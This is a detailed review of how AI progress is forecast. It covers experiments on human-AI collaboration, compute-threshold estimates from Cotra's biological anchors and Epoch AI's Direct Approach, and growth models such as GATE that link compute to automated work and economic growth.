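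Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it is slightly better than their own work, and that their edits lower the quality of much better drafts towards their own level. The experiment did not test this explanation. Participants may also have given the model less information than it had when it worked alone, or stopped once the result seemed good enough.

Studies of other kinds of work have found a similar pattern. According to the review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combining a person with AI tends to add value when the person is stronger at the task and reduce it when the AI is. In one example, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

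Experiments with exam-style questions gave more favourable results. In *ChatBench* (2025), GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B when the models worked alone, but only 5 to 9 points higher when people used them. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed these data, which cover 667 people, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. GPT-4o alone answered 71 per cent of questions correctly and people alone 55.5 per cent. People using GPT-4o did better than either, so the gap between the models did not narrow because users lowered GPT-4o's score. These results may differ from Merali's because GPT-4o was not so far ahead of its users, or because a multiple-choice answer is easier to check than a consulting report.

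The skill of working with AI also seems to be partly separate from skill at the task. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at inferring what the AI knew gained more from it, although they did no better alone. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much users' adjustments contribute to the gains from a better model. The researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with one of OpenAI's image generators, DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, in at least ten attempts. People with the newer model came closer to the target. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced only about half of that improvement, and the other half came from users changing their prompts to suit the better model.

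In that experiment, people could compare each attempt with the target, whereas a consultant gets no immediate feedback on a report. The plateau Merali observed could therefore rise as workers learn to use stronger models. Employers could also stop asking people to revise output that is already better than their own. In either case, a forecaster who treated 4.35 as a permanent ceiling would underestimate the gains from better models.

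### Tool-using tasks and newer agents

Merali found that AI helped more with analytical tasks than with tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Access to AI raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and by $0.34 a minute on tool-using ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.043).

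It is less certain that newer models improved tool-using work more slowly than analytical work. In the main analysis, the time taken fell by 10.7 per cent per year of model progress on analytical tasks and by 4.8 per cent on tool-using ones. After Merali adjusted for participants' backgrounds, abilities and familiarity with AI, the figures were 10.5 and 9.6 per cent. The estimates for compute also do not support a slower rate on tool-using tasks.

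These results also predate the way many professionals now use AI. Participants used the models in a plain chat window, so they had to operate the spreadsheet and send the email themselves, steps that current agents can carry out. The tasks were 20 to 60 minutes long, so the experiment could not measure whether a model helps or hinders over a project of several days.

Software development offers some evidence on agents. METR (2026) compared two experiments in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI allowed on randomly selected tasks. In the first, in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The second began in August 2025, when agentic tools such as Claude Code were spreading. Ten programmers from the first experiment took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new recruits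 took 4 per cent less time, and the interval again included zero.

The change for the returning programmers is much larger than Merali's 8 per cent a year, but METR considers it very weak evidence of the size of the improvement. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than the experiment measured. Merali's experiments are less prone to this bias because participants did not choose their own tasks.

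## Estimating the compute needed for human-level AI from loss curves

Merali's experiments measured how much models help people who still do the work themselves. Two well-known forecasts estimate the training compute needed for a model to do such work alone. Ajeya Cotra wrote the earlier one, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the other, the Direct Approach, in 2023. Both use a fitted scaling relation to set a compute threshold and then estimate when developers will reach it. Some growth models take such a threshold as an input.

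### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra's target was transformative AI, which she defines in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors. Three assume a model that computes about as much per second as a human brain. The others start from the size of the human genome, the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and the computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90 per cent and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

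In the three brain anchors, the brain's computing power determines the number of parameters, N, but not how much data the model needs. Cotra took that from a scaling relation, D ∝ N^0.8. Training compute is then

C ∝ N × N^0.8 × H = N^1.8 × H

H is the horizon, the length of time a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the compute needed by about 32 million.

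In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra explains that the 0.8 exponent came largely from Kaplan and colleagues. It is close to their rule that a model eight times as large needs five times as much data to avoid memorising it. Their compute-optimal split between model size and data would have given an exponent of about 0.37. After the Chinchilla result, Cotra concluded that data should grow in proportion to N, which makes compute proportional to N² × H. For a thousandfold increase in model size, the new exponent gives 1,000 times the data instead of 250 times, so the compute requirement is four times the old estimate, a small change in a forecast whose compute estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

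Chinchilla also weakened the case for basing estimates on brain size. One reader of Cotra's update pointed out that an animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in information faster, so evolution may have made brains larger than the compute-optimal size. If so, a much smaller model trained on more data might match a human. Another reader replied that larger models learn more from each example, and that this may be the ability that matters.

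### How the biological-anchors forecast has aged

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the 2020 report estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a median date of about 2050. Two years later Cotra put the chances at 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a median of 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, thought training with short horizons might be enough, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected.

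Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of Cotra's error to algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI's figures show them becoming three times as efficient. With smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to project that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. If growth were constant, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years at the lower rate and under 12 at the higher.

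Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot optimise directly for a task that no model can yet do. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Davidson's later version of the model gives a date of 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's growth rates. But nobody could have measured those rates in 2020, so this correction doesn't confirm the compute threshold.

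Astral Codex Ten also rules out the shortest horizon because models already do most tasks that take people seconds. This seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which describes the feedback a model gets in training, with METR's, which describes the tasks it can complete afterwards. Models that learned mostly by predicting one token at a time now complete some day-long tasks, which is evidence for short training horizons.

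### Reducible loss as evidence for a judge

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) use the Direct Approach, which is based on how much text a judge must read to tell a model's writing from a human expert's and doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. They assume that if the judge can't tell the two apart over a long enough text, the model is at least as competent as the expert, because any defect would reveal which text was the model's.

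Suppose an ideal judge knows the probability p that human writing gives to each possible next token, and the probability q that the model gives it. Each token the judge reads multiplies the odds that the text is human by p/q, which adds ln(p/q) to the logarithm of the odds. For human text, the average addition is

average of ln(p/q) = average of (−ln q) − average of (−ln p) = loss − E

The average of −ln q is the model's loss, and the average of −ln p is the loss of a perfect predictor. The reducible loss, r, is therefore the average evidence per token. A judge who starts with even odds reaches odds of R to 1 after about

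k ≈ ln R / r

tokens. Halving the reducible loss doubles the length of text the judge needs, as *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* also notes.

The derivation assumes that text has the same statistical properties throughout, so that the average evidence per token converges. The loss measures only the evidence from human text. The evidence from the model's own text can differ, because it depends on how often the model writes things that people would not. Barnett and Besiroglu also allow for the chance that the judge stops at the wrong answer, which shortens the average test by about a fifth at 90 per cent confidence.

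A compute-optimal model with Chinchilla's compute has a reducible loss of 0.22 nats per token under DeepMind's original fit and 0.16 under the refit. The ideal judge would reach odds of 10 to 1 after 10 to 15 tokens, or about one sentence. With ten times the compute, the text a model can write undetected is 43 per cent longer under the original fit and 51 per cent longer under the refit. Making that text ten times as long takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute under the original fit and 5.6 under the refit.

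### The same runs, two thresholds

This illustrative calculation is not from Barnett and Besiroglu. Suppose a model must write 10,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper, before an ideal judge reaches odds of 10 to 1. Its reducible loss can be at most ln 10 / 10,000, or 0.00023 nats per token.

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss at Chinchilla's compute (nats) | 0.224 | 0.157 |
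| Reduction needed | 974-fold | 680-fold |
| Compute exponent | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed, as a multiple of Chinchilla's | 10^19.3 | 10^15.9 |
| Compute needed (FLOP) | 10⁴³ | 5 × 10³⁹ |

The multiple is the reduction raised to the power of one over the exponent. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,600 (3.4 orders of magnitude), although both fits describe the same DeepMind experiments and almost coincide over the range of the fixed compute budgets. The gap widens to 3.8 orders of magnitude with the exponents DeepMind printed to two decimal places.

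For a thousandfold reduction, the number of orders of magnitude of compute needed is 3 divided by the exponent. An exponent of 0.16 gives 18.8 and one of 0.17 gives 17.6, so a difference of 0.01 in the exponent changes the compute threshold more than tenfold. The fits to other sets of runs, with exponents from 0.07 to 0.20, would give between 43 and 15 orders of magnitude.

The target is also far too small for the experiments to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated E with a standard error of 0.03 nats, about 130 times the target. Their E is also the limit for one kind of model, which may be higher than the true unpredictability of language. If a design could never remove the last 0.001 nats, the ideal judge would detect the gap after about 2,300 tokens, however much compute went into training. Commenters on Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* raised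 the difference between the two limits. He replied that they should coincide for a sufficiently flexible model, but conceded that a limited context window would probably make them differ.

### Allowing for human judges

No human judge extracts all the evidence in a text. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore divide the evidence from each token by a slowdown factor, s, so that

k ≈ s × ln R / r

The median slowdown in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is 53, which means that the judge uses about 2 per cent of the available evidence. The figure comes from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff. At this slowdown, Chinchilla's compute would be enough for a model to produce about 540 to 780 tokens, roughly a page, without being detected. The compute needed for 10,000 tokens falls to about 10³² FLOP under the original fit and 10³⁰ under the refit.

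The lower thresholds need less extrapolation, so the gap between the fits narrows to 1.9 orders of magnitude. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* (2024) found a similar difference by running Epoch's code with both sets of values. The refit lowered the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

The choice of fit matters less than the two inputs that Epoch took from its staff poll.

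| Input | Range in Epoch's model | Effect on the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor | 10 to 290 (middle 70%) | 8 to 9.5 orders of magnitude |
| Length of text that must pass | 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (middle 80%) | 11.5 to 13 orders of magnitude |

Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 per cent sure whether a person or a model wrote it, with rewards for speed and good calibration. As a rough shortcut, Barnett suggests that someone who thinks Chinchilla can write a coherent tweet but not a short blog post should choose a slowdown between 10 and 50.

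But the slowdown may not be constant. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, points out that judges who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it. He expects people to misread some evidence as well as underuse it. A model might also write almost perfectly but occasionally make an obvious mistake, in which case the evidence would arrive in bursts.

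*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaces some of Epoch's inputs with forecasts from a tournament. This moves the median date for transformative AI from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' inputs and to 2065 with the superforecasters'. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters gave 3.75 per cent when asked directly, so they evidently reject something in the model besides the inputs they supplied.

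### Why the result is an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the compute needed to imitate an expert as an upper bound on the compute needed to match one, because passing as human is harder than being competent. They give the example of a program that plays Go very well but does not play like a person. Barnett estimated a hard upper bound of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP and a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵, assuming the algorithms of 2022. Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" and lowers it before forecasting a date. It reduces the number of orders of magnitude between the bound and 10²⁵ FLOP to five-sevenths of its original value, so a threshold of 10³² becomes 10³⁰. After this and other adjustments, the model gives a median date of 2029, with an 80 per cent interval from 2025 to 2084.

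Some object that a model could do a job without producing text indistinguishable from a human's. If so, the estimate is still an upper bound on the compute needed, though it may be too loose to be useful. A more serious objection is that producing such text may not be enough to do the job. Readers of *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, another copy of Barnett's post, argued that most science requires experiments, and that an important new paper differs from the papers a model learned from. Some also doubted that a paper's length measures the thinking behind it, since a short equation can take years to find.

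Barnett agreed that science takes more than good reasoning. He said he was trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long stretches, and he found it questionable to assume that transformative AI would follow. On novelty, he replied that models such as GPT-3.5 already wrote original poetry, which suggests that they learn how to produce good text rather than merely copy it. He also accepted that DeepMind's curve, fitted to general text, might not hold for scientific papers.

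The slowdown factor makes the sufficiency problem worse. If an ideal judge cannot find a defect, the model probably has none that matters. But a human judge who misses 98 per cent of the evidence could easily overlook a false step in a proof or an invented measurement, and pass a paper that is worthless. Once the forecast relies on human judges, its threshold is no longer a strict upper bound on the compute needed to do the job.

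Reinforcement learning can make a model competent without relying on imitation, because it rewards a correct answer whether or not a person would have written it that way. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) took GPT-5 as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns to further pretraining compared with reinforcement learning.

Barnett lists as a weakness that a more efficient method than scaling up text prediction could leave the upper bound so far above the true requirement that the approach would be "fairly useless". Epoch AI is more confident, and expects the bound to be no more than a few orders of magnitude too high as long as deep-learning models that predict sequences remain dominant. An error of three orders of magnitude would shift the projected date by three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or by about ten years if growth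 slows to a doubling each year.

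## Growth models that turn compute into automated work

A compute threshold such as Cotra's marks the point at which AI could do all human work. It doesn't cover the years before then, when AI might already do a third of that work. To cover those years, growth models use an automation function, which is an assumed curve relating effective compute to the share of work tasks that AI can do.

Tom Davidson developed this approach in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy. In his framework, capabilities rise continuously with training compute and work on algorithms. He put the threshold for full automation at about 10³⁶ FLOP. He also introduced the FLOP gap, the number of orders of magnitude between that threshold and the compute at which AI begins to affect the economy noticeably. Epoch AI coded the model and put it online, as it describes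 in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Progress can be very fast even though it is continuous. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected AI to go from doing 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh also assume that more compute lets AI do more complex tasks. They mainly study wages, which in their model can keep rising if harder tasks always remain for people, but collapse if AI can do every task.

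### How GATE produces effective compute

*GATE* has the most detailed account of where the compute comes from. Its first module turns spending into effective compute, its second turns that compute into automated work, and its third turns that work into output, part of which pays for more compute. In place of companies and prices, the model has an imaginary planner who divides the world's output each year among consumption, chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital to give a typical household the best possible consumption over time. The planner also divides compute between training and inference. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop.

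The stock of effective compute, C, changes each year by

C × (growth rate of S) − 0.3 × C + I × H × S

where S is software efficiency, H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware provides, and I is the amount of new hardware in dollars. The first term is the gain from running better software on existing chips. The second reflects the 30 per cent of chips that fail or become obsolete each year, and the third is the contribution of new chips.

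Buying chips quickly costs extra because factories take about two years to build. With the model's default settings, increasing the world's stock of chips by 10% in one year costs about a third more than the ordinary price, and doubling it costs ten times the ordinary price.

Hardware and software improve through research:

growth rate of H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × R_H^(λ_H)

growth rate of S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × R_S^(λ_S)

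R is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant set to match the starting growth rate. The exponent λ sets how much extra spending speeds up progress, and φ sets how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises.

| | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate at the start of 2025 | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| φ | 0.077 | 0.32 |
| Change in the growth rate if research spending doubles | +10% | +10% |
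| Change in the growth rate if efficiency doubles | −5% | −20% |
| Rise in spending that keeps growth constant while efficiency rises tenfold | 3.5 times | 190 times |

The last row follows from the equations. If S rises tenfold, R must rise by a factor of 10^(φ/λ) to offset it. Software therefore improves faster than hardware at first but becomes much harder to improve further. The evidence for these exponents is thin. Epoch AI's team based λ loosely on the development of the chess program Stockfish because it had the best data.

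The team also assumes that both kinds of progress slow down as they approach a limit. When efficiency is halfway to its limit on a logarithmic scale, the growth rate is half what the equation gives. The default limit for software is 10,000 times the efficiency of 2025, although the explanation in the appendix gives 100,000. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would reach the lower limit in a little over eight years. The team calls this parameter "highly speculative".

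### Training, inference and digital workers

A developer can use extra inference compute to make up for a smaller training run. In GATE, the capability of a trained model is

C_T × ι^(1/m)

where C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run, ι is the factor by which inference compute rises, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one order of magnitude of training. With the default m of 2, a model trained on 10³⁰ FLOP and run with 100 times the usual inference compute can do what a model trained on 10³¹ FLOP does. The default maximum for ι is 100,000, which is equivalent to about 300 times more training. If a task is still out of reach at that point, only a larger training run will help.

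The number of "digital workers" on a task is the inference compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed for one worker's share. That requirement ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest tasks to 10²⁴ for the hardest. The lower figure is based on an early program for reading handwritten characters, and the higher one on an estimate of the human brain's computation, adjusted upwards. At GATE's starting price for hardware, one digital worker on the hardest tasks would need about $1 million worth of chips. All the inference compute that the team assumes was available at the start of 2025 would have supported only 10,000 of these workers, compared with a human workforce of 3.6 billion. Full automation would therefore have little effect at first without many more chips.

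### The automation function

The function that links compute to automation has three inputs. T is the effective compute needed to automate every task, G is the FLOP gap in orders of magnitude, and f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start. Below T/10^G, the share stays at f₀. Between that point and T it is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ T + G) / G

where C is the model's capability, including any gain from extra inference. Above T, AI can do everything.

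Suppose that T is 10³⁶ FLOP, G is 8 and f₀ is 10 per cent. Automation then begins to rise at 10²⁸ FLOP. At 10³² FLOP, the fraction in the formula is (32 − 36 + 8)/8, or one half, so AI can do 10 + 90/2 = 55 per cent of tasks. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 90/8, or about 11, percentage points. If the gap G were 4 instead, each tenfold increase would add 22.5 percentage points.

| Effective compute (FLOP) | Tasks automated, gap of 8 | Tasks automated, gap of 4 |
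|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 10% | 10% |
| 10³⁰ | 32.5% | 10% |
| 10³² | 55% | 10% |
| 10³³ | 66% | 32.5% |
| 10³⁴ | 77.5% | 55% |
| 10³⁵ | 89% | 77.5% |
| 10³⁶ | 100% | 100% |

At 10³² FLOP, the two curves differ by 45 percentage points, although both reach full automation at the same threshold. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the transition would take eight years on one curve and four on the other. With a gap of 8, a model trained on 10³² FLOP could do 83 per cent of tasks instead of 55 if it used the maximum amount of extra inference compute. But the hardest of the additional tasks would cost 100,000 times as much to run as they would with a sufficiently trained model, so it might be cheaper to leave them to people.

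GATE's default threshold is 10^36.5 FLOP. Automation starts to rise some way below the threshold, and GATE sets this gap at 0.55 of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and the threshold. With the default threshold, the gap is about six orders of magnitude, so automation starts to rise at about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points. A lower threshold narrows the gap, which makes the curve steeper.

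Under these defaults, AI in 2026 can probably do no more of the economy's work than it could at the start of 2025. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even with a tenfold gain from better algorithms and the maximum gain from inference, the total is less than 2 × 10³⁰. A flat share of automated work is consistent with the lack of any large effect on GDP so far, but it is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the time horizon rose from about an hour to 27 hours in the same period.

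### Where the slope comes from

The GATE paper cites Kaplan and Hoffmann as evidence that compute drives AI performance, but their exponents do not appear in its automation function or in the appendix's lists of inputs. GATE's default forecast would therefore not change if the exponent for compute turned out to be half as large as currently estimated.

According to the appendix, the team had "only weak evidence" for the slope and chose a wide range. For the central value, the team assumed that AI will begin to automate substantially more work after about another decade of growth in compute, which it counted as five orders of magnitude. The lower end reflects the view that two orders of magnitude could take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy. Across the range, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 to 21 points.

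GATE takes its threshold from Cotra's biological anchors rather than the Direct Approach, even though Barnett and Besiroglu, who devised the Direct Approach, both worked on GATE. Scaling laws therefore affect the threshold only slightly and indirectly, through the data exponent in Cotra's brain anchors. GATE's threshold ranges from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The shape of the curve relating compute to automation is also an assumption. Under the refit of DeepMind's runs, going from 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.009 nats, and going from 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ lowers it by about 0.0005. In the worked example with a gap of 8, each of these steps automates another 11 per cent of tasks. So if automation depends on loss, smaller and smaller reductions in loss must automate the same share of tasks. This is possible, since success on long tasks seems to improve much faster with compute than loss does.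 But nobody has measured the relation, and the team notes that the model would also work with any other curve.

### Train once, deploy many

Output can grow faster than compute, because a developer who trains a model once can run any number of copies. Epoch AI derives this from two assumptions. Twice as many copies of a model produce twice as much output, and a developer can replace x times as much training compute with x^c times as much inference compute. Together these imply

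output ∝ I × C_T^c

where I is inference compute. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP for training and another 10²⁶ for inference, and that c is 1, close to Epoch AI's estimate. Doubling the inference compute doubles output. Doubling the training compute as well makes each copy twice as efficient, so output rises fourfold with twice the total compute. The exponent c is the same quantity as GATE's m, and at the default value of 2, output would rise eightfold.

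Human labor does not scale this way, because each worker must be educated separately. Human economies have a weaker version of the effect, since research done once can make everyone more productive, and AI systems would benefit from such research too.

In an economy where AI systems make the chips they run on, the same relation makes growth accelerate. Each doubling of the number of chips eventually doubles training compute, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c. Epoch AI's example only illustrates the mechanism, because it assumes that chips never wear out and that all output goes into making more of them.

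The effect also has limits. Developers can trade training for inference only over a few orders of magnitude, and every product takes some minimum amount of computation. In GATE, once the largest training run is big enough for a task, further training does not reduce the computation that task requires. Increasing returns therefore apply only to tasks that models can just barely do. The price of a product will also fall if AI greatly increases its supply, so the value of the output will grow more slowly than the quantity.

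### From automated tasks to growth

GATE's last module combines all tasks into one measure of work, W, which produces output together with capital K:

Y = A × K^0.35 × W^0.65

The tasks are complements, so an abundance of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Suppose that AI can do a share f of tasks in unlimited amounts and that nothing else changes. With the default settings, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f) if displaced workers cannot switch to other tasks, and by (1/(1 − f))^1.65 if they switch freely. Automating half of all tasks therefore only doubles output in the first case and roughly triples it in the second. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that such bottlenecks will limit any growth explosion.

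Bottlenecks of this strength still allow very fast growth. If the automated share rises from 10 to 30 per cent and workers can switch tasks freely, output rises by about half, even without new factories. If this happens over two years, the economy grows by 23 per cent a year. Under GATE's default slope, that increase in automation would take a little over one order of magnitude more effective compute.

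Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, ran the full model both on its own and with three additions that slow growth. In the runs with these additions, research brings a much smaller benefit than the planner would otherwise expect, workers cannot change tasks, and the planner sees a 50 per cent chance that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks.

| Version of GATE | Tasks that AI is able to do | Growth of world output |
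|---|---|---|
| Default | 30% | Can exceed 20% a year |
| Default | 50–70% | Over 30% a year |
| With all three additions | 40% | 12% a year |
| With all three additions | About 100% | Over 30% a year |

For comparison, the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century peaked at around 12 per cent. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks and the three additions to slow growth much more than they did.

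These runs are a weaker test of robustness than they seem, partly because they all use an automation function that eventually reaches 100 per cent. Also, according to the GATE paper, the alternatives the planner considers follow the true curve exactly until they level off, so the planner is never unsure about the threshold or the slope, the two inputs with the weakest evidence.

### The $25 trillion question

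In the default run, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Actual investment was far lower. The GATE paper puts compute spending at about $200 billion in 2024, and the AI industry now invests close to $1 trillion a year. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project was among the largest commitments when Potlogea and Ho wrote.

The recommended investment is large because the possible gain is large. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. Spending half of one year's wages to bring full automation forward can therefore pay for itself. Including the lower benefit from research barely changes the result. Including the planner's uncertainty as well reduces investment to about 15 per cent of world output, which is still more than $15 trillion.

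Potlogea and Ho see the discrepancy as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, although they say one must also weigh AI's harms to others. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or taxes, or doubt that robots will become cheap enough. They also concede that the model could be wrong in ways that investors can see. This last explanation deserves considerable weight, because the case for $25 trillion depends on a threshold and a slope that nobody has measured.

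The shortfall also undermines the model's dates. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. That growth depends on enormous early investment. With a small fraction of that investment, effective compute reaches the rising part of the curve much later. Ordinary growth in 2027 would therefore refute the model's spending assumption but provide little evidence about its automation function.

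### What the GATE team leaves out

Some of the omissions make GATE's forecasts too low. In the model, AI does not speed up research outside hardware and software, and there is no ordinary technological progress, so A in the output equation stays constant. The team left these effects out partly because including them can make growth infinite in finite time, which the model's solution method cannot handle. GATE also cannot represent a rapid improvement in software that outpaces the rest of the economy. Some AI researchers therefore consider it far too conservative.

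Other omissions bias the results in the opposite direction. The model assumes that data never run short and that physical work is no harder to automate than office work of the same complexity. Its list of tasks is fixed, so no new jobs appear for people. In reality, competing companies would make the investment decisions, and a few powerful ones might hold back supply. Adoption also takes time, as sceptics have pointed out.

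Effective compute is a simplification, since some better algorithms reduce the compute needed for existing abilities without adding new ones. The paper also cites a study by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph which found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs above roughly 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Even after the maximum gains from software and inference, the default threshold of 10^36.5 effective FLOP corresponds to about 10³⁰ real operations, which is within that range. The model's separate limit on the heat that all the world's chips can give off is much further away.

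Potlogea and Ho argue for optimism about growth with only moderate confidence, since errors are possible in both directions. They think it is a mistake to put the chance that growth will be able to exceed 30 per cent a year by the end of the century below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent. They criticise confident sceptics more than confident believers, and describe the sceptics as dominant among economists. Because so much of GATE rests on assumption, its results seem to be better evidence that fast growth is consistent with standard economics than that it is likely.

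### Measuring what compute does for research

A few studies estimate an elasticity for compute from data. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied the effect on research, the channel that GATE omits. They collected data on 151 computer-vision models and based their estimates on 136 of them, 96 that classify images and 40 that detect objects. For each model, they measured its improvement over the models researchers were then trying to beat, and related this to its training compute and the team's skill. They estimated skill by training a neural network to predict a paper's citation count from its authors' records.

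Across both tasks, a 1 per cent increase in compute was associated with a 0.145 to 0.176 per cent larger advance, and a tenfold increase with one 40 to 50 per cent larger. The elasticity for skill was about 0.28 to 0.30. These figures imply that a laboratory in a competitive market should devote about a third of its budget to compute. American universities spend about 4 per cent of their research budgets on equipment and software, and most scientific fields spend less than 20 per cent.

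The distinction between compute and skill matters for growth because a society can build computers much faster than it can train scientists. In the study's growth model, technology eventually improves at a rate of

(β + γ) / (1 − β − θ) × n

where β is the elasticity for capital (compute, in this case), γ is the elasticity for researchers, θ describes how much existing knowledge helps new research, and n is the growth rate of the workforce. If all research came to depend on capital as much as computer vision does, the study estimates that productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4 per cent a year. The American average since 1948 is 1.2 per cent.

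That doubling depends on taking γ = 0.4 from earlier literature instead of using the study's own estimate. With that value, the estimated share of capital in research spending, θ at 0.5 and n at 1 per cent, the formula reproduces the published range. With the study's own β and γ, it gives only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. The finding that AI research depends heavily on compute is therefore much better supported than the forecast of faster growth.

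The elasticity also may not apply to other fields. Both tasks had plenty of labelled images, and Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that extra compute may help less where data are scarce. They expect the result to carry over because similar methods work in many fields. But drugs found with the help of more compute would still have to go through trials.

### A growth model with an estimated scaling exponent

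The 2026 preprint *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* comes closer to putting a scaling law into a growth model. It relates the average benchmark scores of 131 AI models to their training compute and finds an exponent of 0.064. Taken literally, this means that doubling a model's score takes about 50,000 times the compute. For 56 recent large models, the exponent is 0.159, which would mean about 78 times the compute.

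Neither figure is a sound basis for a projection. Compute explains less than 5 per cent of the variation in scores across the full sample. The models were not all scored on the same tests, so a strong model scored on a very hard test can have a lower average than a weak model scored only on easier ones. The average score in the full sample is already 52 per cent, so no amount of compute could double a typical model's score.

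The preprint's exponent of 0.064 describes how fast test scores rise, while the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues found describe how fast loss falls. The preprint treats them as agreeing, but there is no reason for them to be equal, and the similarity is probably a coincidence.

The growth model then uses this exponent, β, to set how productive AI is at research:

efficiency = constant × C^β × min(1, M/M*)

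where C is accumulated compute, M is the stock of AI capital and M* is a critical mass that AI capital must reach to be fully effective. This assumes that if a model's benchmark score rises by one per cent, so does its value as a researcher, for which the preprint offers no evidence. The value of β is also inconsistent, at 0.064 in the estimation and 0.08 in the baseline for the scenarios.

The preprint's main result is that TFP will grow by 4.2 per cent a year in 2050, compared with about 1 per cent before AI. However, this acceleration is largely an input, because the calibration sets initial TFP growth at 4.6 per cent, while the preprint's own historical comparison puts it at 1.1 per cent in 2024. The preprint also describes the date at which AI capital reaches critical mass, about 46 years from now, as a result that the calibration did not target, but uses that date to choose M*.

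The estimated exponent, β, has almost no effect on the forecast for 2050 because accumulated compute in the model only about triples in 25 years. With β at 0.064, this raises AI's research efficiency by only 7 or 8 per cent. By comparison, the compute used for the largest real training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. A larger β slightly lowers growth in the model, because the preprint measures compute in units that keep C below 1 for about 30 years, and a number below 1 shrinks when raised to a higher power. A different choice of units would reverse this effect.

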